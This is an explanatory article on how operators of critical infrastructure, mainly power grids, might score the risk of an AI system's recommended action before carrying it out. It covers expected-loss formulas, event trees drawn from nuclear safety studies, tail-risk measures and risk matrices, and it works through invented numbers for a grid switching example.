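# Scoring the risk of AI recommendations in critical infrastructure before acting on them: methods and their limits

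## What it means to score an AI recommendation before acting on it

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure endangers the public or the economy. Operators run these systems through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a sensor on a power line or the controller that opens a valve. In some control rooms, an AI system now uses measurements and forecasts to recommend an action, and someone has to decide whether to carry it out.

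Scoring a recommendation means judging its risk before anything physical happens. In its usual technical sense, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries, cites the same definition. The score might be a sum of money or only a word such as "high", but it should help someone choose between acting on the recommendation and doing something else.

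### Where AI advises operators today

Most of the well-documented cases come from electricity. The Dutch grid operator TenneT has a control-room tool named GridOptions that proposes ways to reroute power around congested lines by switching equipment in substations. *GridOptions tool*, a paper on the first version, lists three advantages: switching saves money on congestion, the recommendations come quickly, and the search can find solutions that operators had not been using. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* places GridOptions among the first AI-based tools in grid control rooms and notes that these tools only inform and recommend. Britain's National Energy System Operator, NESO, found switching tools partially developed and operational at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but still considered the technology to be at an early stage.

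Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has a tool called the Optimizer that used to advise operators. Since 2025 it has calculated how much control energy (the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) the grid needs and activated it automatically (Swissgrid, 2026). When a tool acts by itself, nobody checks a score before each action, so any judgement of risk has to be built into the software or the rules around it. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, is keeping its tools advisory. Khan (2026), its chief strategy officer, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

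There is less evidence outside electricity. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, is working on AI assistants for rail and air traffic as well as power grids. It argues that these systems demand faster decisions than traditional control-room tools can support, while humans remain accountable. In industrial plants, the advice may concern maintenance. CISA's list of established and potential uses includes models that analyse a site's stored sensor data to predict when equipment will need work. A wrong recommendation of that kind may lead a plant to replace a part too early, but staff usually have days to consider it, whereas a grid operator with an overloaded line may have minutes.

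Some tools do not propose actions, so there is no action to score. For example, a tool from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) sorts control-room alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. Its answers can still influence what an operator does next.

### From proposal to execution

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives an inside account of how operators at RTE, the French grid operator, handle a problem they see coming. They think of a remedy, mostly from experience, and try it in a simulator before they use it. An AI tool takes over the search for the remedy, which operators have long done by hand.

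Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, set out the whole sequence for a switching recommender that planners at two European grid operators are testing. Their program is an evolutionary search, which varies and selects candidate solutions, and not a trained model, but the steps would look much the same with either:

1. The program loads a model of the grid and the forecast for the period in question.
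2. It generates switching combinations at random, keeps the better ones and varies them further. A simplified power-flow calculation lets it test tens of thousands of candidates per second. That still covers only a sliver of the possibilities, since the larger of the two test grids allows roughly 10<sup>19</sup> combinations of up to three substation changes and two line disconnections.
3. It ranks the candidates by the overload that remains. The ranking includes overloads that would appear after a single outage, because a grid has to stay within its limits when any one important element drops out (engineers call this the N-1 rule).
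4. It puts a selection of the best candidates through a full power-flow calculation, which is slower and more accurate.
5. A planner looks at the proposals that survive, runs further studies if necessary, and accepts or rejects them.
6. Operators carry out the accepted switching and deal with any remaining overload by other means, such as changing generator output.

The ranking in step 3 scores how well a switching would work if the grid model and the forecast are right. It adds up overloaded megawatts and fixed penalties for each overloaded line, but it doesn't measure risk because it includes no probability that the recommendation is wrong. The top candidate could also be the most dangerous one on the list. Westerbeck and colleagues acknowledge that heavy switching can cut congestion costs a great deal but also moves the grid away from its well-understood normal layout into less secure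 states. They found it hard to put a cost on that trade-off, so their program gives planners a range of options from cautious to drastic.

A risk score would have to come after the full calculation and before execution, which leaves little time for it. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to do the whole search by hand, and Belgian planners aim for under 30. The program therefore has to finish within 15 minutes to leave time for human review. To meet that limit, it leaves the checks on short-circuit currents and dynamic stability (whether the grid settles again after a disturbance) to the operators. Day-ahead planning still allows more time than a network that is already overloaded, where, as *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) points out, the correction has to come before the disruption spreads.

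The reviewer can also be an AI agent. In *RestoreBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on simulated grids, one agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a manoeuvre without access to the grid or a simulator. The proposal is not binding. A second agent, which can run simulations, may confirm it or choose a different manoeuvre.

### The action, the model and the deployment

The risk of one action is different from the accuracy of the model that proposed it. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) trained an agent by trial and error on a simulated grid with 118 substations, then tested its switching plans when the forecast was wrong. In two of the altered forecasts, they moved all wind output up or down by 10%. In two others, they raised it by 25% on one side of the grid and lowered it by 25% on the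 other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share did much worse, with overloads that they call potentially disastrous. They acknowledge that four altered forecasts are a limited test. An operator deciding whether to act on a recommendation needs to know which group it belongs to, and the agent's average performance is not enough to determine that.

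The chance that a particular recommendation is wrong can be much higher than the tool's overall error rate. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If 950 of them were made on ordinary days and only 5 of those were wrong, the other 15 errors fall among the 50 made on unusual days, for an error rate of 30% on those days. The error rate also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. The same switching mistake might have no effect on a Sunday when the grid is lightly loaded, but black out a city on a cold weekday evening.

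Deciding whether to deploy a system is different again, because a company makes that decision once, or renews it from time to time, and it covers thousands of future actions that nobody has seen yet. Srivastava (2026), whose proposed evaluation method *R-BED* has not yet been validated empirically, stresses that the decision concerns a configured system: the model together with its data, tools, permissions and safeguards. A model that is acceptable when it can only write to a planner's screen might be unacceptable when it can open breakers. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, EPRI and more than 25 founding members are developing a shared risk framework, documentation templates and an open-source toolkit to help utilities determine whether an AI application is ready for operational use. Even if a tool passes such an assessment, operators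 still have to decide whether to open a particular breaker at a particular time. The deployment assessment can give them an initial estimate of how often the tool goes wrong.

### Failure, harm, severity and probability

A failure is an AI recommendation that is wrong for the actual situation. Harm is the damage that follows when someone carries out an action, so a failure stopped in review causes no harm. Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, measured in money, outage hours or people affected.

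Srivastava separates how often an AI system fails from how often a failure leads to harm because each needs its own evidence. Tests of the system show how often it fails. Measuring how often failures lead to harm requires letting them happen under controlled conditions and checking whether the reviewer or the protective equipment stops them. Better training data might make failures less frequent without changing how often they lead to harm. Severity requires different evidence, such as how many customers depend on the line.

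Every probability also needs a unit, such as per recommendation or per year. If a tool makes ten recommendations a day and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, it will produce a wrong one about every five days. If 2% is instead the chance of a wrong recommendation in a whole year, it will produce one about every fifty years.

A recommendation that meets its specification can also cause harm. Suppose a recommended switching action clears every overload that the program was designed to consider, but lowers the short-circuit current at a substation so far that the protective relays there no longer detect a fault. The next fault may then destroy equipment. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of tools that recommend switching, because their models can be inaccurate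 or lack a constraint that matters. The paper proposes generating several different options and letting an expert's feedback steer the search.

The relay case counts as a failure under the definition above because the recommendation was wrong for the actual situation, even though it met the specification. A test that only compares recommendations with the specification will miss such cases and give a failure rate that is too low.

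Harm can occur without any error. Grid operators may deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the system, which can be the right decision and still leave a district without power. Srivastava treats harm from intended behaviour as a separate pathway with no failure term, because a calculation that starts from the probability of failure would miss it.

### The running example

Suppose a transmission line in a power grid is overloaded, and an AI system recommends that operators open a connection inside a substation. This would split the lines that meet there into two separate groups, so part of the power would take another route. The alternative is to pay some power stations to produce less and others to produce more.

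*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) explains that switching is cheap because it uses circuit breakers the grid already has, and that it can change power flows across the whole network, whereas changes in generation act more locally. Switching is also quick, while starting up a power station can take hours, as Marot and colleagues note. But because switching can affect the whole network, its side effects can also reach further, so the example includes a small chance of a cascade, a chain of failures in which each one overloads or disconnects more equipment.

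All the numbers below are invented.

| Quantity | Value in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of changing generator output instead | €200,000, certain |
| Risk of changing generator output | none, by assumption |
| Probability that the switching recommendation is wrong | 2% |
| Catch rate (share of wrong recommendations that review stops before execution) | 70% |
| Harm if operators carry out a wrong switching, in 99% of cases | local outage, €5 million |
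| Harm if operators carry out a wrong switching, in the other 1% | cascade, €2 billion |

Westerbeck and colleagues put the cost of congestion management in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024, or about €8 million a day, so always taking the safe alternative would be expensive for an operator.

For simplicity, the example assumes that a correct switching action clears the overload, costs nothing and harms nobody, and that review never rejects a correct recommendation. It also leaves out the cost of the generator change, which the operator would in reality have to pay when review stops a wrong recommendation. Finally, it applies the same 70% to errors that would cause a local outage and errors that would start a cascade, although a reviewer might well be better at spotting one than the other.

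People disagree about how to judge a case like this. Some would calculate the expected loss of the switching, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, and compare it with the €200,000. Others would use a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into a rating such as "medium" or "high". A third group would calculate a harm bound, a figure that the true probability of harm should not exceed under stated assumptions, and allow the switching only if that figure is low enough. Still others would leave the action unscored and limit the damage a wrong switching could do through hard limits, which are restrictions outside the AI system that no recommendation can override.

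## Calculating the expected loss of acting

The operator in the example has to weigh a guaranteed bill of €200,000 against a small chance of a much larger loss. An operator who knows only that the switching is "low risk" and the generator change is "expensive" can't tell how much it is worth paying to avoid the risk. Multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected loss in euros for each option.

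Doing nothing also has an expected loss, measured on the same scale as the expected loss of acting. For example, an overloaded line may fail while the operator waits for a better forecast. A procedure that examines only the AI's recommendation will miss this loss. The need to compare options is probably the best argument for calculating expected losses, because any action looks bad if its risk is considered alone, but every option open to the operator involves some loss or risk.

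Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that verbal ratings also generally leave out dependencies, such as a flood that disables a pump and its backup at the same time. In one of her examples of a calculation changing people's priorities, she and her colleagues modelled the risk that anaesthesia poses to patients in otherwise safe operations, where about 1 in 10,000 suffers brain damage or dies. Hospitals worried most about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol, but ordinary distraction and incompetence mattered much more in the model. Recertifying practitioners reduced the modelled risk by 23 to 29%, and regular simulator training reduced it by 16%. These percentages come from a model that relied partly on expert opinion, not from accident counts before and after a reform, so they show that a calculation can redirect attention but not that it saves lives.

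### The decision rule

The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. One justification is that a company making thousands of similar decisions will pay roughly the average loss per decision, so the option with the lowest average is the cheapest in the long run. This argument is weaker when a single loss could bankrupt the company, because the company may not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

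Decision theory offers a justification that also covers one-off decisions. Paté-Cornell traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann's axioms about rational preferences. For example, preferences shouldn't run in a circle, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could be persuaded to pay for each swap and end up with the original option. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function can assign each outcome a number for how good or bad it is for that person, such that they always pick the option with the highest expected utility. Minimising expected loss in euros is a special case, which is correct only if every additional euro of loss is equally bad, whether it is the first or the two-billionth.

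In the Bayesian view that Paté-Cornell takes, a probability expresses how strongly all the available evidence, including expert judgement, supports a claim. It doesn't have to be a frequency from past data, so an operator can put a probability on an error that has never happened, though that number may not be trustworthy.

### Event trees and the nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of accidents that nobody had seen. *WASH-1400*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how early reactor designers avoided this problem (Bartel, 2016). They listed credible mishaps, such as losing the outside power supply, and designed the plant to withstand each one. They considered a meteor strike possible but not credible.

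In one early attempt to calculate the probabilities, in the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, recognised that these numbers were far too optimistic and attributed the error to common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several safety systems. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if the same technician has maintained both incorrectly, the true figure may be close to 1 in 100.

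In 1972, the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for another attempt. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed to calculate the probabilities of a vast number of failure chains and add them up. The resulting study, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), took three years and cost about four million dollars. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, a method for identifying what can go wrong and estimating how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

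Its main tool for describing accidents was the event tree, which starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond. One branch might depend on whether the emergency cooling starts, and another on whether the containment building holds. Each route through the tree is one possible accident. Its probability is the probability of the initial failure multiplied by the probability of each branch along the route, given the earlier events on that route. Because each branch's probability is conditional on those events, the tree can account for failures with a common cause.

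The branch probabilities came from fault trees. A fault tree starts with a failed system and traces back to the combinations of broken valves, faulty pumps and human errors that could have caused the failure. Engineers often have failure rates for the parts, so they can estimate how often the whole system will fail even if it never has.

The running example can be drawn as a small event tree. The initial failure is a wrong recommendation. The tree branches first on whether review stops it and, if not, on whether it causes a local outage or a cascade.

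| Route | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation correct | 0.98 | €0 | €0 |
| Wrong, review stops it | 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 | €0 | €0 |
| Wrong, carried out, local outage | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.00594 | €5 million | €29,700 |
| Wrong, carried out, cascade | 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00006 | €2 billion | €120,000 |
| Total | 1 | | €149,700 |

The expected loss of switching is €149,700, which is less than the €200,000 for changing generator output, so under the rule the operator should switch. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that if the operator waits, there is a 5% chance that the line fails and causes a €5 million local outage, and that otherwise the overload passes at no cost. Waiting then has an expected loss of €250,000, the highest of the three options.

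About 80% of the expected loss of switching comes from the cascade, which has a probability of 6 in 100,000. The decision therefore depends mostly on an outcome the operator will almost certainly never observe.

### What the reactor study got right and wrong

A study by the NRC put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the study, and a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis examined it for a year. Bartel reports that the panel endorsed the methods but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainties and that its executive summary promised too much. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted after a small loss of coolant, a type of accident the study had found to be much more important than people had thought. The NRC's short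 retrospective, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), credits the accident with rescuing the study's reputation.

The study was better at finding the accidents that mattered than at stating how much confidence to place in its totals. That is more encouraging for someone who wants to know where a recommendation could go wrong than for someone who wants to compare €149,700 with €200,000. NRC argued that, for very small probabilities, an error of a factor of ten or more often does little to reduce the usefulness of a result. That is reasonable when the things being compared are very far apart, and the study estimated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The grid operator's two options are much closer. If the expected loss of switching is just over a third higher than calculated, the generator change becomes the cheaper option.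 An error of that size in the failure probability alone would be enough, because the expected loss is calculated by multiplying by that probability.

The study also did not apply the decision rule. It reported deaths, injuries and property damage separately and left society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. An operator who wants a single total must also put a price on an hour without electricity and, in the worst cases, on a death. Some people reject the calculation at this point. Its defenders can answer that an operator already puts a price on a risk when deciding whether to pay €200,000 to avoid it.

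### Expected loss in grid operation

Like the early reactor designers' approach, the N-1 rule covers every important element, however rarely that element fails. An expected-loss check would instead give each possible outage a probability for the coming hour and a cost, calculated as the electricity customers would lose multiplied by a price per unit.

An expected-loss calculation and the N-1 check can give different answers. Suppose a plan fails the N-1 check because of a single transformer, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in the next hour and would cause €20 million of damage if it did. The expected loss is €200. Spending €200,000 to avoid it makes no sense on an expected-loss calculation, but the N-1 rule requires the operator to act. In a storm, a plan can pass the N-1 check and still have a high expected loss, because two lines may be likely to fail together and the check removes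 only one element at a time.

The switching program of Westerbeck and colleagues does part of the expected-loss calculation, but it doesn't multiply the overloads after an outage by the probability of that outage or convert them into the cost of lost supply. A full calculation would need outage probabilities that change with the weather, a simulation of what follows each outage and the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and it would have to finish in the few minutes available.

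### Srivastava and Sah's formula

In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, condensed the event tree for an AI system into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

F is a failure, H is harm, S is severity, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(F) is the probability of a failure. P(H|F,A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. E[S|H] is the average severity when harm occurs.

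The derivation takes three steps, and each one needs an assumption.

1. Divide the cases into those with harm and those without. The expected loss is P(H) × E[S|H], plus whatever the company loses when there is no harm. Srivastava and Sah assume that this second part is zero.
2. Divide the cases with harm into those that follow a failure and those that don't. They assume that harm requires a failure, so the second group is empty and P(H) = P(F|A) × P(H|F,A).
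3. Assume that the automation level does not affect how often the system fails, so that P(F|A) is simply P(F). Putting this into the first step gives the formula.

In the example, the average severity is 0.99 × €5 million + 0.01 × €2 billion = €24.95 million. The formula gives 0.02 × 0.3 × €24.95 million = €149,700, the same result as the event tree.

The 0.3 is the share of wrong recommendations that get past review. Using it as the probability of harm relies on a second result from the paper, that P(H|F,A) equals the probability that a failed output is executed. This holds if harm can occur only after execution and every executed failure does harm. The example satisfies both conditions because its numbers do not allow for harmless mistakes. On a real grid, the operator would have to multiply 0.3 by the share of executed errors that cause damage, which would lower the expected loss.

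Of the other assumptions, the one that ignores losses without harm matters little here. Paying for the generator change in the 1.4% of cases where review stops a wrong recommendation adds only €2,800, for a total of €152,500. The assumption that harm requires a failure excludes deliberate power cuts. The third assumption, that automation does not affect failures, is the most doubtful. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that companies may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, and that such systems may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases. They also leave open whether severity changes with automation.

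The formula is mainly useful for comparing ways to spend money on safety. Srivastava and Sah give an invented example of a bank whose AI handles 1,000 credit applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each failure that causes harm costs $50,000 on average. If human review cuts the share of failures that cause harm from 85% to 15%, the expected loss falls from $1,275,000 to $225,000 a month, enough to easily justify spending $100,000 a month on reviewers.

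The same reasoning applies to the grid. Halving the failure probability from 2% to 1% would reduce the expected loss by €74,850, and so would halving the share of errors that get past review, so the operator should buy whichever is cheaper. Srivastava and Sah believe that companies spend too much on better models and too little on oversight. They may well be right, but they have no spending data to support this, and they leave all empirical testing of the framework to future work.

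### The Knight Capital case

Their only real case is Knight Capital, a US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, the firm installed new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. It lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped the system.

Srivastava and Sah try to work out how likely the failure was. They set the loss equal to the formula, with 0.9 for the middle factor and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million for severity:

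$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives a P(F) of about 0.98. They conclude that failure was almost certain each time Knight deployed software this way.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The left side of the formula is an expected loss, which is an average over all possible outcomes. The $440 million is the loss from a single outcome, so it can't be used to work out how likely the failure was. If the true failure probability had been 1%, the expected loss would have been 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 million = $4.5 million, and Knight could still have lost $440 million on the day the failure occurred.

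The 0.9 is also a problem because it is Srivastava and Sah's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how automated Knight's trading was, while the formula requires the probability that a failure causes harm. In their credit example, an automation level of 0.9 goes with a probability of 0.85. Putting 0.85 into the Knight equation gives a P(F) of 1.04, but a probability can't exceed 1. The relationship could be different in trading, but a method that produces an impossible answer after such a small change isn't measuring how often the software fails.

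The $500 million is also the wrong input, because the formula requires the average severity and this figure is an estimated maximum. If the estimate had been $1 billion, the same calculation would have given a failure probability of 49%.

Srivastava and Sah go on to use the 0.98, estimating that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, a reduction of 83%, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million, a reduction of 90%. Both percentages come from comparing a hypothetical average with one actual loss, and they assume the probabilities after the improvements. They also conclude that Knight should have shifted its spending substantially from model accuracy to deployment controls. But by their estimates, better testing would have reduced the expected loss slightly more than stronger oversight, and they don't compare the costs of the two.

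Estimating the failure probability would have required knowing how many comparable software releases there were and how many failed. The paper makes a similar point later, warning that incident databases favour conspicuous events and that researchers need to count the deployments in which nothing went wrong. This does not affect the algebra of the formula. The case still illustrates well an error that automation carried out faster than people could stop it, but it provides no estimate of any of the three factors.

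### The revised formula

Srivastava published a revised version in November 2026 as part of his R-BED framework:

E[L<sub>F</sub>|A] = P(F|A) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H,F,A]

The formula looks almost the same, but A now stands for the whole configured system instead of its automation level alone. All three factors may change with the configuration. The formula now allows for failures that depend on how a company deploys the system.

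It also needs fewer assumptions because it covers less. L<sub>F</sub> is only the loss from a failure that leads to harm and is zero in every other case, so the formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. Harm from intended behaviour or misuse requires a separate calculation.

If the grid operator abolishes review to save time, only the middle factor in the original formula changes, from 0.3 to 1, and the expected loss rises to €499,000. But reviewers also report the errors they catch, and the developers use those reports to correct the system. If the failure probability rises from 2% to 3% without these reports, the expected loss is €748,500. The original formula leaves out this increase unless someone remembers to change P(F) by hand.

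The disadvantage is that old measurements may no longer be valid. An operator who measured the failure probability with one weather feed can't assume that it holds with another. Srivastava also cautions that the formula is true by definition and is not a validated method for forecasting losses. He applies it only to harms measurable in real units, so damage to a company's reputation, for example, needs a separate assessment.

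### How an average can hide a catastrophe

The expected loss from switching is €149,700, but the actual loss is nothing in 99.4% of cases and either €5 million or €2 billion in the rest. A switching action that cost €149,700 every time would have the same expected loss, but few people would consider the two equally safe.

If the operator faces this decision 100 times a year and always switches, the chance of at least one cascade in ten years is about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the company will have saved around €170 million compared with changing generator output, and its records will contain nothing worse than some local outages. The expected saving, including the cascades, is only about €50 million, so an operator judging from experience would probably think the policy much better than it is.

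Averaging can make a disaster look small. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the most expensive accident would cost about $14 billion and had a probability of about one in a billion per plant per year, which adds about $14 to a plant's average annual loss. The study kept such accidents visible by publishing curves of how likely accidents of different sizes were.

Finance uses two measures that concentrate on the bad end of such a curve. The 99% value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Applied to the example, they give very different results:

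| Measure | Switching | Changing generator output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | €149,700 | €200,000 |
| Value at risk, 99% | €0 | €200,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | €14.97 million | €200,000 |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | €5 million | €200,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 99.9% | €124.7 million | €200,000 |

At the 99% level, the value at risk of switching is €0, because harm occurs in only 0.6% of cases and the measure excludes losses beyond its cut-off. At 99.9%, it is €5 million, and would still be €5 million if the cascade cost €200 billion. Expected shortfall includes the cascade because it averages losses across the worst cases. The worst 1% of cases contains all the harm, so the average loss there is €149,700 ÷ 0.01 = €14.97 million.

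The table calculates expected shortfall by averaging over exactly the worst 1% (or 0.1%) of cases. Srivastava instead defines it as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, which works when losses vary smoothly. In the example, however, the 99% value at risk is zero and no loss is below zero, so this definition would give the ordinary average of €149,700 and again obscure the catastrophic loss.

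Expected shortfall also has a drawback for judging a single action, because averaging only the worst outcomes makes a gamble look worse than its overall average but leaves a certain cost unchanged. The switching would fail this test even if the average covered the worst 70% of cases. An operator who used expected shortfall for every action would buy the safe alternative nearly every time. It makes more sense as a limit on the total risk a company takes on over a year.

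Both measures also depend on the shape of the tail, and few grid operators have seen enough cascades to estimate it. Srivastava recommends tail measures only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise he would examine a severe but plausible scenario without giving it a probability and ask whether the organisation could withstand it. The grid operator would ask whether the company and the region could cope with a €2 billion blackout, however unlikely.

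### Weighting losses for aversion to disaster

Supporters of calculation reply to these objections by keeping the rule but changing how losses are measured. Paté-Cornell agrees that an expected value is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, for whom an additional euro of loss is worse when the loss is already large. Such a person should convert losses to a scale that gives large losses disproportionate weight, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss on that scale.

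Suppose the company counts every euro lost in a cascade as two euros and leaves other losses unchanged. Switching then scores €29,700 + 2 × €120,000 = €269,700, and the company should change generator output instead. The decision reverses at a weight of about 1.4, which represents only a modest aversion to disaster.

The weight can't be derived from data. In Paté-Cornell's view, there is no right or wrong attitude to risk, only the decision maker's preferences, and she wants to keep these out of the probabilities. If an engineer who fears a blackout quietly doubles the probability of a cascade, the result in this example is almost the same as with a weight of two, but nobody can tell afterwards how much of the probability came from evidence and how much from fear. A company should also choose the weight before it sees a recommendation and use the same one every time, because otherwise it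 can pick a weight that justifies what it already wanted to do.

It is less clear whose preferences should count on a power grid. Most people who would lose power in a cascade have no part in the decision, and a company that considers only its own finances may choose a weight too low for them. Paté-Cornell expects that an analyst may prefer to err on the side of caution when a decision affects people's safety.

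An AI system may already have a weight built in. If it minimises plain expected loss, it will recommend the switching, while an operator who counts cascade losses double should refuse, even if both use the same probabilities. Paté-Cornell therefore argues that the system's attitude to risk must be visible and that users must be able to change it.

Choosing the weight more carefully can't correct a poor estimate of the tail. With the weight of two, the score for switching is about €54,000 if 0.1% of executed errors start a cascade, and €2.4 million if 10% do.

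## Sorting recommendations into risk categories

A risk matrix needs less information than an expected-loss calculation because it uses broad categories of likelihood and severity instead of exact probabilities and costs. Its rating can also determine what happens next, such as whether an operator has to approve the action.

### The case for categories

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that companies building advanced AI could adopt. They strongly recommend risk matrices, which are easy to use and give managers and auditors a clear picture of the risks. Ease of use matters in a control room, where a planner with 45 minutes to find a remedy does not have time to build an event tree but can choose categories for likelihood and severity in seconds.

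A matrix also lets people discuss different kinds of harm together, because an organisation can define "severe" separately for money, injuries and reputation. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that the UK's National Health Service requires its matrices to cover clinical, safety, financial and reputational risks and to give consistent results when staff from different professions use them. Putting a death and a €10 million loss in the same column is still a judgement about what a death is worth, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that such judgements have no single correct answer. But a group can often agree that two harms belong in the same column even when it could never agree on exactly how much of one equals the other.

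Users also say that categories avoid false precision. If the evidence only shows that a tool is wrong between 1% and 10% of the time, writing "1–10%" is more honest than writing "2%". This is a good argument for numerical ranges but a poor one for words, which people can interpret very differently. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) mentions intelligence analysts whose readings of "serious possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%.

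For infrastructure, the main benefit of risk ratings may be that they let operators decide in advance who must approve what. A night-shift supervisor then doesn't have to negotiate over whether an action needs a second signature, and an auditor can check afterwards whether staff followed the rule.

### Building a matrix for the grid operator

In the usual procedure described by Koessler and Schuett, an organisation defines two scales, typically with three to five categories each, and states the period that the likelihood scale covers. It then assigns a priority to each combination of categories and can attach a decision rule to each priority. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, has five likelihood categories, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and each step up multiplies the likelihood by about five.

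The grid operator in the running example might use the following matrix. Its boundaries are invented, and likelihood means the chance that a single recommendation causes harm.

| Likelihood of harm | Under €1 million | €1–10 million | Over €10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1–10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose the software automatically carries out recommendations rated low-risk, and an operator must review those rated medium-risk. The operator refuses any rated high-risk and changes generator output instead.

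Without review, the switching recommendation has a 2% chance of causing harm. The severity is harder to choose, because a wrong switching would probably cause a €5 million outage but might cause a €2 billion cascade. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the best-known critique of the method, argues that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. The example shows why:

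| What the assessor rates | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The most likely harm | 2% | €5 million | Medium | An operator reviews the switching |
| The worst possible harm | 2% | €2 billion | High | The operator changes generator output |
| The cascade, with its own probability | 0.02% | €2 billion | Medium | An operator reviews the switching |
| The most likely harm, after review | 0.6% | €5 million | Low | The software switches automatically |

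If the assessor chooses the medium rating, the expected loss is lowest, at €149,700, compared with €200,000 for refusing the switching and €499,000 for carrying it out without review. The medium rating gives this result only because the invented boundaries happen to put the switching in that category.

The low rating in the last row rests on a circular argument. The likelihood falls to 0.6% only because a reviewer stops 70% of the errors, but nobody reviews an action rated low. An operator who uses ratings to decide which actions to review has to estimate the likelihood as if there were no review.

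The rating also depends on how finely the assessor divides the risk. The switching gets a high rating as one risk with a 2% likelihood and an average severity of €24.95 million, but it becomes two medium risks if the assessor splits it into an outage and a cascade. Koessler and Schuett warn that a more detailed description produces more risks with lower ratings, and they recommend keeping the level of detail as consistent as possible. Otherwise, a developer who wants an AI tool to run without review could divide its risks until each one looks small.

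Clear definitions may not be enough to make assessors agree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt attribute the disagreement to assessors' worldviews and beliefs, which are seldom stated. Engineers who share a grid model might agree more closely than people judging leisure activities, but they would still have to decide whether to rate the outage or the cascade.

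### Current schemes for rating AI

Some recent schemes adapt the matrix to AI by replacing the likelihood scale. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate how much a decision depends on the AI's output and how serious a wrong decision would be. They adapted their matrix from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices and also drew on US Food and Drug Administration guidance.

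| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low AI influence | Medium AI influence | High AI influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High | Medium | Medium-high | High |

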